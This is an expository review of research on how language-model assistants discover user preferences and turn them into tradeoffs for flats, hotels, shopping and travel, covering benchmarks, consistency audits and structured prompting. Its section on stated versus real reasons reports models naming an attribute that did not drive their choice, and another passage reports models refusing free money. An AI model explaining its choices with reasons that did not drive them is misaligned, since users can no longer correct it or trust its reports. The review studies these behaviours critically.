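An adviser has to ask about the right attribute before it can measure that attribute's weight. PrefDisco, by Li and colleagues, tests this skill with explanations instead of products. For example, one simulated patient wants reassurance and plain words, while another wants technical detail. Each user cares about only a few of 20 to 25 possible attributes and has a weight for each of those few. An explanation's score is the weighted sum of its ratings on them.

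The 21 models answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after asking questions, and with the user's full profile. The answers given after asking questions were scored on a scale where 0 is the generic answer and 100 is the answer written with the full profile. Across 210 combinations of model and task, the highest score was 40.3, and 61 scores (the 29% quoted earlier) were below zero.

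Models that asked more questions tended to do better (a correlation of 0.445). But when Li and colleagues forced them to ask two, four or eight questions, asking more improved results on social reasoning and worsened them on maths and science. Adapting answers to the user also reduced accuracy, which presumably matters even to a user who likes simple language. The models got 65.2% of the underlying problems right with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions.

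It is unclear whether the attributes the models missed were the relevant ones, because PrefDisco used a language model to decide which attributes mattered to each user. That model's decisions matched the majority view of three human annotators 61.5% of the time, when guessing would have matched about 50%.

In later work, several of the same researchers asked whether training could improve the questions. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, took four of PrefDisco's tasks, with 20 to 30 attributes each, and users who cared about two to four of them. Their system, Pep, learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. Someone worried about the safety of a medicine, for instance, probably also wants reassurance. Pep then asks five questions and infers the rest. These are average scores on the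 same kind of scale, from 0 for a generic answer to 100 for one written with the full profile:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask informative questions | 25 |
| Same model, trained by rewarding good final answers | 68.5 |
| No questions, assuming average preferences | 75.5 |
| Pep | 80.8 |

Pep needs about 10,000 parameters, while the language models have eight billion. The trained language model learned to ask questions that suited the average user, and on one maths task it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. When two users gave different answers, Pep asked them different next questions 39–62% of the time.

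However, guessing, without asking any questions, that everyone is average beat both versions of the language model. Pep's five questions improved on that guess by only about five points. Choosing the questions carefully also mattered little, since five well-chosen questions did as well as six random ones. Knowing how preferences go together is what helped, and the untrained language model had no chance to learn this.

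That knowledge may not transfer to people. Language models wrote PrefDisco's personas and preference profiles, so Pep learned which preferences go together in model-written profiles. Real users are probably less stereotyped, which would make both Pep's inferences and the average less accurate. Users with unusual tastes lose the most from such guesses, as in the model of when to ask and when to guess. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the final answers and graded them, so the same standard for a reassuring explanation shaped the answers and their scores.

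### Shoppers who don't yet know what they want

All these simulated users start with complete preferences, which the adviser has to discover. Saracay and colleagues dropped that assumption in June 2026 with COPREF, a model of users who partly construct their preferences during the conversation, and COSHOP, a shopping test built on COPREF.

COPREF borrows three categories of feature from economics. People can state a preference about a search feature, such as the size of a hiking boot, as soon as someone asks. They can judge an experience feature only after seeing examples, and a credence feature only after an explanation. For example, someone who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on a boot's sole, can't say how much they want until they learn that it affects where they can safely walk.

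The researchers based these categories partly on their survey of 25 sweater shoppers. If a participant answered a question right away, the attribute counted as a search feature for that person. If they asked for examples, it counted as an experience feature, and if they asked for an explanation, it counted as a credence feature. The attributes fell into all three categories for 11 participants and into two for the other 14. Gender was the only one of the ten attributes that fell into the same category for everyone, so a designer can't simply mark certain questions as needing an explanation. The participants were mostly young and were recruited through word of mouth, but the finding that shoppers differ in what they understand seems safe.

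In COSHOP, an assistant helps simulated shoppers find a target item, which is a piece of clothing, a film or a book that a real customer bought or rated highly. A shopper looking for clothes starts with preferences about an average of four of the roughly 37 attributes that apply to the target. The assistant has up to five turns to ask questions, show examples and explain things. A question, example or explanation adds an attribute to the shopper's preferences only if it suits that attribute's category. The assistant then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far.

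Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. In conversation, none of the five models exceeded 56% for any type of product. GPT-5.2 scored 56% for clothes but only 6% for books. Averaged over the three product types, it scored 57.0% when asking was enough to bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

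The conversations show what went wrong. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, a fifth of them to confirm something the shopper had already said clearly. The models showed examples but often described them only in terms the shopper already knew. No model explained technical features unprompted. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Shoppers sometimes failed to recognise the right item when they saw it. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but shoppers chose it only 56% of the time.

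I would treat the size of the drop with caution, though, because COSHOP assigns the categories in an odd way. It infers them from real customers' past purchases, without asking those customers what they understood. An attribute of the target becomes a search feature if the customer bought items with the same value unusually often, an experience feature if they did so about as often as the catalogue would predict, and a credence feature if they rarely did so.

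By this rule, price is a search feature for only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers, so asking the other 86 about their budget achieves nothing. Sixty of them need to see examples first, and 26 need an explanation. For all 100 readers, the author's name requires an explanation. Real shoppers would find many of these questions easy. The software that interpreted the conversations read only 74% of the questions correctly.

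Other simplifications make the shoppers too easy to help. One example or explanation is always enough, and they never change their minds. Even when questions alone could bring out every preference, GPT-5.2 failed 43% of the time, so the odd categories can't fully explain the failures. Newer models may do better, especially if their developers train them to explain more.

People may answer a questionnaire even when they don't understand the question. A first-time hiker asked to rate the importance of lug depth from 0 to 100 may well put 50, and the software will multiply by that number even if it doesn't reflect a preference. Chat assistants could avoid this by explaining the term first, but in COSHOP they didn't. The sweater survey, an online form, handled the problem with two extra buttons, one for examples and one for an explanation. A chat assistant could offer the same choice with each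 question, and ask for a weight only after the person has seen what the attribute changes.

GUIDE would need something similar. Its discovery phase depends largely on what clients say, so it is likely to miss an attribute they have never heard of.

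## Audits of the tradeoffs models make for a user

Researchers can look up a simulated user's weights, whereas a real renter is more likely to write that they want somewhere affordable but would pay somewhat more for space or a much shorter commute. To recommend a flat, a language model has to turn "somewhat more" into an amount, even if it never states one. Nobody can check that amount against the renter's true weights, but researchers can check whether the model uses the same amount each time.

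### One value, two questions

Ford and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, ran an audit of this kind in July 2026. They gave models a description of what a person wanted, then asked how much the person would pay at most for single items and what price change would make two offers equally attractive to that person.

Suppose a model estimates that the renter would pay at most $1,700 for flat A and $2,240 for flat B. At the listed rents of $1,400 and $1,900, A costs $300 less than it is worth to them and B costs $340 less, so the price change that makes B as good a deal as A should be +$40. If the model gives −$100 instead, its three answers contradict each other. Software would then pick B if it used the maximum prices and A if it used the price change.

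In general, if *U*(*x*) is the most the person would pay for item *x* and *p* is its price, the offer is worth

*U*(*x*) − *p*,

and the price change should equal the difference in worth between the two offers. It doesn't matter how the renter combines commute and size, because each flat gets its own value. The rule does assume that an extra dollar of rent always counts the same. A renter who can't afford more than $2,000 would break it for a good reason. They would name $2,000 as the most they could pay for B and for C, yet at equal rents they would rather have C. None of the descriptions in the audit gave a figure for such a limit, so this is unlikely to explain much of the result.

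The audit covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of users for each, such as a renter who put low rent first and another who put space first. Six models each answered 300 questions 15 times, always in a fresh conversation. For each description, Ford and colleagues searched for the item values that came closest to reproducing the model's average answers, then measured the remaining error. They also estimated how much error random variation alone would leave.

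Every model failed the joint test of whether its answers were consistent for all nine descriptions. The table shows the remaining error in dollars and as a percentage of the average listed price. The last column gives the number of comparisons in which answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Reversed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
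| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 1 of 48 |

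The hotel figures look worst partly because of the study's design. There were only three different rooms, so the researchers could adjust only three values to fit 23 answers. For apartments, they could adjust 21 values to fit 39 answers, which hides more of any inconsistency.

Large errors also didn't always change the choice. Five of the six models had no reversals for hotels, while five of Claude's six reversals were for flights, where its average error was only $17. Whether an error changes the choice depends on how close the offers are. For the renter who values a minute at $18, B is $40 a month better than A, and even the smallest apartment error in the table is almost that large.

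Qwen failed on four of the nine descriptions and the other five models failed on all nine, but this doesn't show that Qwen was more consistent. Its remaining errors were the largest of the six models for flights and hotels and the third largest for apartments, so its answers to the same question must have varied more. That variation makes contradictions harder to tell from noise.

Ford and colleagues also tested whether a model's estimates of the value of small changes, such as successive 20-square-foot additions to a flat, add up to its estimate for the whole change, as they should. In a supplementary test with four such sequences, the average mismatch was 0.5% to 8.3% of the price, depending on the model, when the change was split into two steps, and 10.5% to 36.2% when it was split into 16. Four sequences are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results are a reason for caution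 about building up a person's tradeoffs from many tiny questions.

The audit used no human data. People also contradict themselves when they price bets and choose between them, so the results don't show that models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. Ford and colleagues suggest asking the same questions of people who wrote their own descriptions. That would also show which kind of question, if either, reveals what those people want.

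### Prices implied by hotel bookings

An assistant that books hotels may never state what a harbour view is worth, but researchers can infer a price from its choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms for a user. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night, and their features came from a 2015 study of what guests would pay for at a Hong Kong hotel. For each model, the researchers fitted a weighted sum to the choices and divided each feature's weight by the weight on price. These are the results in Hong Kong dollars when the models knew nothing about the user:

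| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People in the 2015 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

The guests' figures are only a reference for Reusens and colleagues, not the correct answers for an unknown user. The disagreement between models is more worrying. When the user hasn't mentioned refunds, Llama's choices imply a price for a refund almost four times as high as Gemini's do.

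The wording of the options also affected the prices. Cutting the prompt's long description of the club, which mentioned breakfasts and evening cocktails, roughly halved the implied price of access. Adding a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets almost doubled Gemini's price for the harbour view and more than quadrupled the other two models' prices. Some of this may be reasonable, since a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might not. But a hotel can add a passage about sunsets for free, and a guest who relied on the model would then pay more for the same view.

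Information about the user had even larger effects. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying and wanted them to be comfortable, Gemini's implied price for club access reached HK$92,562 a night, almost 29 times the cost of the most expensive room. This figure is not an amount Gemini would spend, because the calculation divides by the weight on price and gives very large results when that weight is near zero.

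When the prompt included a sentence describing a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room in every pair, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of pairs. That one sentence led Gemini to choose on price alone, though a real student with uncertain plans might pay slightly more for a refundable booking.

Past choices can mislead a model too. Three earlier bookings in which the user took the more expensive room raised the models' implied prices for club access to between 6 and 10 times their original levels. When Gemini also received the description of the business traveller, it chose as if a higher price were itself an attraction, which a guest who had paid more for a view or a refund would not want.

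### What an hour of waiting is worth

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same Antwerp group, measured the price models put on a user's discomfort. The researchers offered each model money on the user's behalf, for example to delay an appointment, and the model could only accept or refuse. They varied the sum to find the amount the model accepted half the time.

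| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Waiting 60 minutes for food | Electric shock at half the user's pain limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
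| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Five of the six models required more money for an hour of waiting hungry than for an ordinary hour of waiting, which makes sense. But the amounts differ greatly, and Llama and Gemini accepted about €1 for waits of up to five hours. The prompt gave the models little to base an amount on beyond the fact that the user had no other plans that day.

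Cedro and colleagues then changed the wording of the 60-minute offer. A price difference between appointments could be justified, since seeing a doctor may be more urgent than getting a haircut, but a difference between languages is harder to justify. Llama's price rose from €0.96 in English to more than €1,000 in Chinese, while Claude's fell from €11.09 to €5.94. Writing the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49.

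Every model sometimes turned down or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. People are often suspicious of free money too. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced or removed these refusals in the waiting scenario for most models, but it also lowered Mixtral's price for an hour from €7.95 to €0.55. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may give quite different prices, so someone who relies on one today would still need to check how it values their time.

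### Steady rankings, unsteady amounts

Models can be very consistent about which of two things is better. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes in areas such as public policy and animals. For each model, a ranking fitted to some of its choices predicted the others, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. These were the models' own preferences, not a user's, and the models weren't asked for amounts.

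Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar split in investment advice. Twelve models picked portfolios from short lists that gave only the expected return and the standard deviation, a measure of how much returns vary. Buchanan and Foster scored each portfolio as

expected return − *β* × average squared return,

where a higher *β* means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. With returns written as decimals, the average squared returns are 0.0125 and 0.0544. The second portfolio wins if *β* is below 0.07 ÷ 0.0419, or about 1.67, and the first wins if it is above. All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so a client who said nothing about risk could get a different portfolio from each company's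 model.

Each model ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of its preference could shift when the researchers changed a portfolio's position in the list or added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two. These shifts change the model's choice only when it rates the options almost equally. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results may not apply to assistants that reason before answering.

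*PriceBench* (2026) measures how much booking agents will pay for quality, and these amounts also changed with the prompt. A mild description of the client raised them for all six models tested, in one case from $70 to $215. Reasoning before answering lowered them for all five models tested with it, in one case from $1,020 to $147. No model switched from favoring price to favoring quality, or the reverse.

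A model can get the direction of a user's preference right and still get the tradeoff wrong. Even if it reliably treats rent as most important, it could recommend flat A, B or C, depending on how much money it assigns to a minute of commuting.

### The reason given and the reason that counted

A user could ask the assistant why it chose a flat and correct it if the reason is wrong. This works only if the stated reason is the real one. For the renter who values a minute at $18, B beats A mainly on commute, because the time saved is worth twice as much as the extra space. An assistant that weighed the flats this way but recommended B "for the space" could lead the renter to correct the wrong thing.

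*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four small models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted attribute weights to each model's choices on 400 problems and used them to predict its choices on 100 new ones. For each new problem, they multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the two options' ratings on it, and treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the real driver.

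The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices, but the models named the inferred driver, the attribute that contributed most to the choice, only 61.0% of the time. Some of these mismatches were near ties. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the clearest driver.

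Because the fitted weights are only estimates, Freedman and Toni also tried deleting attributes from the problems in 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the inferred driver of its choice. Deleting the inferred driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for deleting the named attribute. The models almost never named a deliberately irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their explanations were plausible even though they often pointed to the wrong attribute. The problems were artificial and had no user whose priorities the model had to follow, so models could name the wrong attribute more or less often when a user has stated their priorities.

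### Knowing which gaps matter

If models fill gaps in a description unreliably, they may only need to ask about the gaps that matter. *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, by Li and colleagues, tests whether they can tell which ones do. In one of its problems, four flatmates rank four flats and want the flat whose worst ranking is best. Flat 1's worst ranking is third, and each of the other flats is ranked last by at least one flatmate.

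The researchers then hide part of the first flatmate's ranking. If the model doesn't know whether this person ranks flat 1 second or third, flat 1 wins either way, so the model should act. If it doesn't know whether this person ranks flat 1 or flat 2 last, the answer decides between those two flats, so the model should ask. In another version, the flatmates set limits on rent and commuting time that no flat meets. More questions about their tastes can't help, so the model should propose relaxing one of the limits.

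The problems come in pairs like this, with the same kind of gap but different right responses, so a model can't do well by always asking. GPT-6 Astra chose the right response on 92.6% of 4,320 problems and got both problems right in 85.6% of pairs. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 87.2% and 76.4%. Most of Claude's errors (468 of 551) were of the same kind as Astra's, on problems where it already had enough information to act.

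In PrefDisco, models seemed to ask too few questions. The two results are compatible because the missing information is obvious in these problems, whereas in PrefDisco the model has to work out which of the user's preferences are missing. Models may respond more to whether a gap is obvious than to whether filling it would change the advice.

More explicit instructions made the models more accurate. On a set of 2,160 problems, Li and colleagues spelled out what each kind of answer had to contain, and accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% for Astra and from 85.7% to 90.6% for Claude. When they also required supporting evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference, Astra reached 97.6% and Claude 94.2%. The models got no new facts about the flatmates, so the gains came from how they had to set out their answers. But these problems give exact rankings, and a model that works through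 them correctly could still misjudge what a renter means by "somewhat more".

### Who should supply the numbers

In an ordinary chat, the renter sees a recommendation and a reason, but not what the assistant assumed a minute of commuting was worth. If the renter asked, the assistant would be giving another explanation after the fact, which may not match what drove the choice. The renter can use a stated price to check the recommendation only if the assistant then calculates the recommendation from that price.

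Some systems do calculate scores, but with weights from a language model. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), by several of the researchers who later ran the Cornell audit, describes one. The model generates a weight for each numerical attribute from the user's description. Software puts the attributes on a scale from 0 to 1 and finds the option with the highest score. The model then revises the weights based on that option, and the cycle repeats.

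This makes the weights visible, so a user or developer can question them, but it doesn't make them the user's own. The arithmetic is exact, but the weights come from the step that the audits found to be sensitive to the form of the question. Weights on a 0-to-1 scale also have no clear meaning if the model sets them without information about the best and worst levels on the list. In the Madrid housing test, the system did no better than chance when it used weights taken directly from the interviewing model.

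It would be safer to use the model for tasks it does more reliably, such as identifying which attributes a description mentions and which way the person leans on each, and to ask the person for the amounts. If a developer does need the model's estimates, asking for each one in two forms would expose some of the bad ones. Ford and colleagues recommend running their audit on the items a system will handle before relying on its numbers, and checking the model's judgements against real people's where possible. For the renter, that check could be a single question about how much more rent they would pay for a 15-minute commute instead of a 45-minute one.

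## Structured prompts, explicit utility functions and calculators

Suppose the renter has answered the adviser's questions and values a commuting minute at $18 and a square foot at $1.20. The assistant still has to apply those numbers to the flats, and it can do so with more or less structure.

The least structured method is a prompt that tells the model to score each flat out of ten on every attribute before recommending one. A careful model would give flat A 10 for rent and 0 for commute and size, flat B 4, 7 and 5, and flat C 0, 10 and 10. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, B gets 51 points and the other two get 50. But the model only estimates these scores. If it gave B's commute a 6 instead of a 7, B would drop to 48 and come last.

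With more structure, the model writes down a utility function, a formula that gives every option a score:

score = 1.2 × square feet − 18 × minutes − rent.

A and C both score −1,730 and B scores −1,690, so B leads by $40 a month, as before.

With the most structure, the model only turns the conversation into a formula, and ordinary software applies it to every flat on the list.

### Prompts that ask for scores

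Basu, whose study found that models acknowledge patients' values without fully acting on them, also tested whether better prompts would help. The two test cases were based on care workers' notes. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. The study ran each case 13 times on each of four models, for a total of 104 trials. One of the 13 runs included no stated preference, and the other 12 included one, such as wanting the safest option even if it might help less.

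In each trial, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Basu measured the shift by dividing the change from the no-preference rating by four, the largest change the scale allows. Eight of the 12 statements implied a clear direction.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift | Statements that moved the rating the expected way |
|---|---|---|---|
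| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |

(Basu's discussion also puts the shift at 3% to 7% of the maximum, which looks like the result of dividing by four twice.)

A small average shift doesn't prove that a model ignored the patient. Claude and Gemini started at 2, so their ratings could fall by only one point. The average also included the four statements with no clear direction, such as wanting a simple treatment plan. The results for individual statements are more informative. Gemini's rating rose by two points on average when the patient wanted to live as long as possible despite side effects, but didn't change when the patient put quality of life first.

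Basu then tried six additions to the prompt, using only GPT-5.2 and the chest discomfort case:

| Addition to the prompt | Average shift | Moved the expected way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values and how each affected the decision | 0.146 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment on several criteria in a decision matrix | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
| Report the model's own default values and how the patient's changed them | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
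| Explain what would change for a patient with the opposite values | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Follow examples of how values should affect advice | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt audit the recommendation | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |

The decision matrix and the self-report each raised agreement with the expected direction from 0.500 to 0.625, or one more statement out of eight. No gain was statistically significant. Basu recorded the audit's output but never used it to revise the recommendation, so the audit version just repeated the ordinary prompt. Two of its 13 ratings still changed, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

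Listing the patient's values did not help. GPT-5.2 already acknowledged them every time, so the harder part was presumably deciding how much each should count. A decision matrix makes the model compare treatments on several criteria, but the model still chooses the scores. In this study it also rated its own recommendation, so the rating could have improved without a change in the recommended treatment.

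Structured prompts have helped in other tests. *One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025) tested models on multi-criteria decisions from three fields. The models' answers matched the reference answers about 60% of the time, and about 70% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or included worked examples. These were early 2025 models, and the reference answers did not come from individual users with their own priorities.

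Some prompts spell out a whole decision procedure. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), one prompt has the model choose three to five criteria, compare them in pairs on Saaty's 1-to-9 scale and rank the options. Another provides the finished weights and has a model name the best option. Neither prompt ensures that the model's top choice has the highest weighted score. The weights are also the model's own unless the person has stated some tradeoffs.

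### A formula for the model to maximise

*UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) replaces a goal stated in words with a formula written by the designer. The model estimates each term of the formula for each candidate, combines the estimates and returns the candidate with the highest total.

In Marom's test, three models saw how each of 20 people had rated 100 films, then recommended ten from the next 50 that person had watched. A film counted as a hit if it was both a comedy and a romance and the person had rated it at least 4 out of 5. The formula was

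expected rating × probability that it is a comedy × probability that it is a romance.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.2 hits per list when the prompt said the person was in the mood for comedy and romance movies, and 4.7 with the formula. GPT-5.4 improved from 5.3 to 5.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4.2 to 5.0. A stricter prompt that ruled out anything outside these genres helped Gemini a little but not the other two.

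The improvement may come mostly from removing an ambiguity rather than from using mathematics. "Comedy and romance movies" could mean films of either kind, whereas the formula requires a film to be both. Marom didn't test a plain sentence asking for films that are both.

The formula also has to suit the decision. Multiplying scores works for requirements, since a film with no romance should score zero for someone who requires it, however good the film is. But it works badly for tradeoffs. If we multiply the flats' scores on the 0-to-1 scale, A and C both get zero because each is worst on something, so B wins for every renter. That includes the thrifty renter (weights 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15), for whom B is worth about $138 a month less than A. Multiplying each score by its weight first wouldn't help, because that changes every flat's result by the same proportion.

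Marom's advice is to multiply requirements and add up everything else. To tell them apart, the designer asks whether an option that fails completely on one point but does well on all the others is still in contention. If the renter who values a minute at $18 really can't pay more than $2,000, the formula becomes

(1 if rent is at most $2,000, otherwise 0) × (0.5 × rent score + 0.3 × commute score + 0.2 × size score).

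C then scores zero, while A and B keep their usual scores.

Marom also recommends defining each term as something observable, which models can estimate more reliably. "A commute that doesn't wear me out" might become "home before the nursery shuts at six", but that leaves out the renter's dislike of crowded trains. Marom acknowledges that if a formula omits something important, the model will maximise a substitute for what the person wants.

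### Averaging over uncertain outcomes

In UtilityMax, the model does the arithmetic itself. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system for decisions with uncertain outcomes, uses ordinary code instead.

Uncertainty can change which flat is best. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the renter's employer will let everyone work from home, so that commuting no longer matters. All three flats would then get full marks for commute, and A would score 0.80, B 0.62 and C 0.50. Weighting these scores and the current ones by their probabilities gives A 0.58, B 0.55 and C 0.50. A scores higher than B if the chance of working from home is above 11%.

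DeLLMa first prompts the language model to list unknown factors that could affect the user's goal and to rate how likely each possibility is, in words such as "somewhat likely". Code converts the words into probabilities and uses them to sample possible futures. The language model then ranks small batches of outcomes, each combining one option with one future. Code turns the rankings into scores with the Bradley-Terry model described earlier and picks the option with the highest average score.

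Liu and colleagues tested this by asking which fruit a farmer should plant to earn the most. DeLLMa chose correctly in 73.3% of 120 problems, compared with 33.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. On a similar task with shares, the figures were 64.2% and 35.0%.

The 120 farming problems are all the possible shortlists of two or more fruits from the same seven, in the same year. The most profitable fruit is therefore the right answer to 63 of them, so a method that happens to favour that fruit will do well.

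The forecasts also contributed little. In a smaller version of the farming test using GPT-4, replacing them with equal probabilities lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 58.3%. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from making the model compare many specific outcomes and averaging the results.

The farmer wanted only revenue and the investor wanted only a high return, so the test doesn't show whether DeLLMa can learn a personal tradeoff. The researchers also compared the model's preferences between outcomes with their own. The model agreed with them on 65% to 70% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on 77.5%. For a renter, DeLLMa would fit its scores to the model's guesses about the renter's preferences, and audits have found that such guesses can contradict each other.

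### When a weighted sum finds the favourite

Flat-hunters usually have more than three options, and a model may struggle to compare hundreds at once. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* tests two methods for handling long lists. In LISTEN-U, the method described earlier, the model keeps revising a set of weights. In LISTEN-T, the model picks a winner from each of several random batches of options and then chooses among the winners, without using a formula.

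For each of four tasks, one experienced person described what they wanted and ranked their favourite options. To calculate a measure they call concordance, the researchers generated 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the option with the highest weighted sum was one of the person's favourites. The last column gives the chance of picking a favourite at random.

| Task | Options | Favourites | Concordance | Random pick |
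|---|---|---|---|---|
| University exam timetables | 4,938 | 11 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| Flights from Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| Flights from Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 0.336 | 0.056 |

LISTEN-U did best when concordance was high, as it was for the Ithaca flights, and could fall behind when concordance was low. LISTEN-T was more consistent across tasks.

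For headphones and the Chicago flights, random weights did much worse than picking an option at random, probably because weighted sums favour extremes, while many of these people's preferences had limits. The Chicago traveller wanted to leave after 3:30 on Friday afternoon but still arrive in time for a good night's sleep. If a weighted sum favours later departures, a flight's score keeps rising with its departure time until midnight.

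The researchers tested this explanation with a second description of the headphones that contained no strict requirements. Concordance rose to 0.244 and LISTEN-U did significantly better, while LISTEN-T stayed about the same. But the descriptions also differed in other ways (the second shopper didn't care about price, for example), so dropping the requirements may not account for the whole improvement.

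An adviser can't calculate concordance for a new user, because that requires a list of the user's favourites. But the adviser can watch for words such as "must" and "at least", remove the options that don't meet those requirements, and apply the weights only to the rest.

The researchers also ran a test without the description of what the person wanted, leaving only the model's role and the definitions of the attributes. Llama 3.3 70B then did worse at LISTEN-T on all four tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no clear difference in most cases. Gemini may therefore not have been responding to the person's preferences in those cases, and some of its good choices may have been flights or headphones that most people would like.

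### Passing requirements to a solver

A solver is software that searches for an option that meets a set of exact conditions. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model translate travel requests into code for a solver. The resulting plans met every requirement for 93.9% of the test requests, compared with 10% when o1-preview planned alone with all the necessary information. If the requirements conflict, the solver identifies the conflicting ones and the model suggests which to change.

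Models have improved since then, so the size of that gap is out of date. The solver is still guaranteed to find a plan that meets the conditions in the code, if one exists and it has enough time. But the test accepted any plan that met the requirements, whether or not the traveller would have preferred another.

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models found the best trip. Its simulated travellers had firm requirements and one thing to minimise or maximise, such as the total price or the number of wish-list features. Leading commercial models met the requirements in 70% to 90% of tasks but found one of the best trips in only 20% to 60%.

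These tasks involved no personal tradeoffs for the models to misjudge, and the main problem was that the models looked at too few options. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and run code raised the share of its trips that were among the best 10% from 57% to 66%. Without code, it rarely searched widely, and its results were worse when it did. Code makes a long list easier to handle, but it can't rank options the assistant never retrieved.

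Solvers can also handle preferences that aren't absolute. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) presents MeetMate, which turns chat messages about a meeting into short programs that check each possible time. MeetMate gives each preference a priority based on its wording. In one example, a preference worded with "need" ranks first and one worded with "if possible" ranks fourth. Users can ask to change the order.

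GPT-4 wrote these programs well. About 96% of the meeting times they accepted satisfied the wish, and they accepted 94% of all the times that satisfied it. GPT-4 was worse at recognising wishes that MeetMate lacked the information to handle, with about 80% accuracy.

However, MeetMate uses priorities rather than weights, so it satisfies a higher priority before any lower ones, no matter how many there are. People often say they "need" things they would give up for enough money. If the thrifty renter wrote that they "need" a 20-minute commute, a version of MeetMate for flats would recommend C, which is worth $300 a month less to them than A.

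Fixed limits can cause the same problem. *TripTailor* (2025), another travel-planning test, found that some plans that went slightly over budget were still good. If the renter who values a minute at $18 sets a limit of $1,850, a solver will discard B at $1,900, even though B is their best flat by $40 a month. An assistant could avoid this by also showing the best option just outside the limit.

People can also check what goes into the calculation before it runs. In *LAPPI* (2025), a model suggests items that fit a request, along with reasons, and the user selects which to include. For someone who wants to experience art in Paris, for example, the items are places to visit.

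### Correct sums with the wrong inputs

Software applies a formula's weights the same way to every option, but it can't check whether the weights, scores or list of attributes are right.

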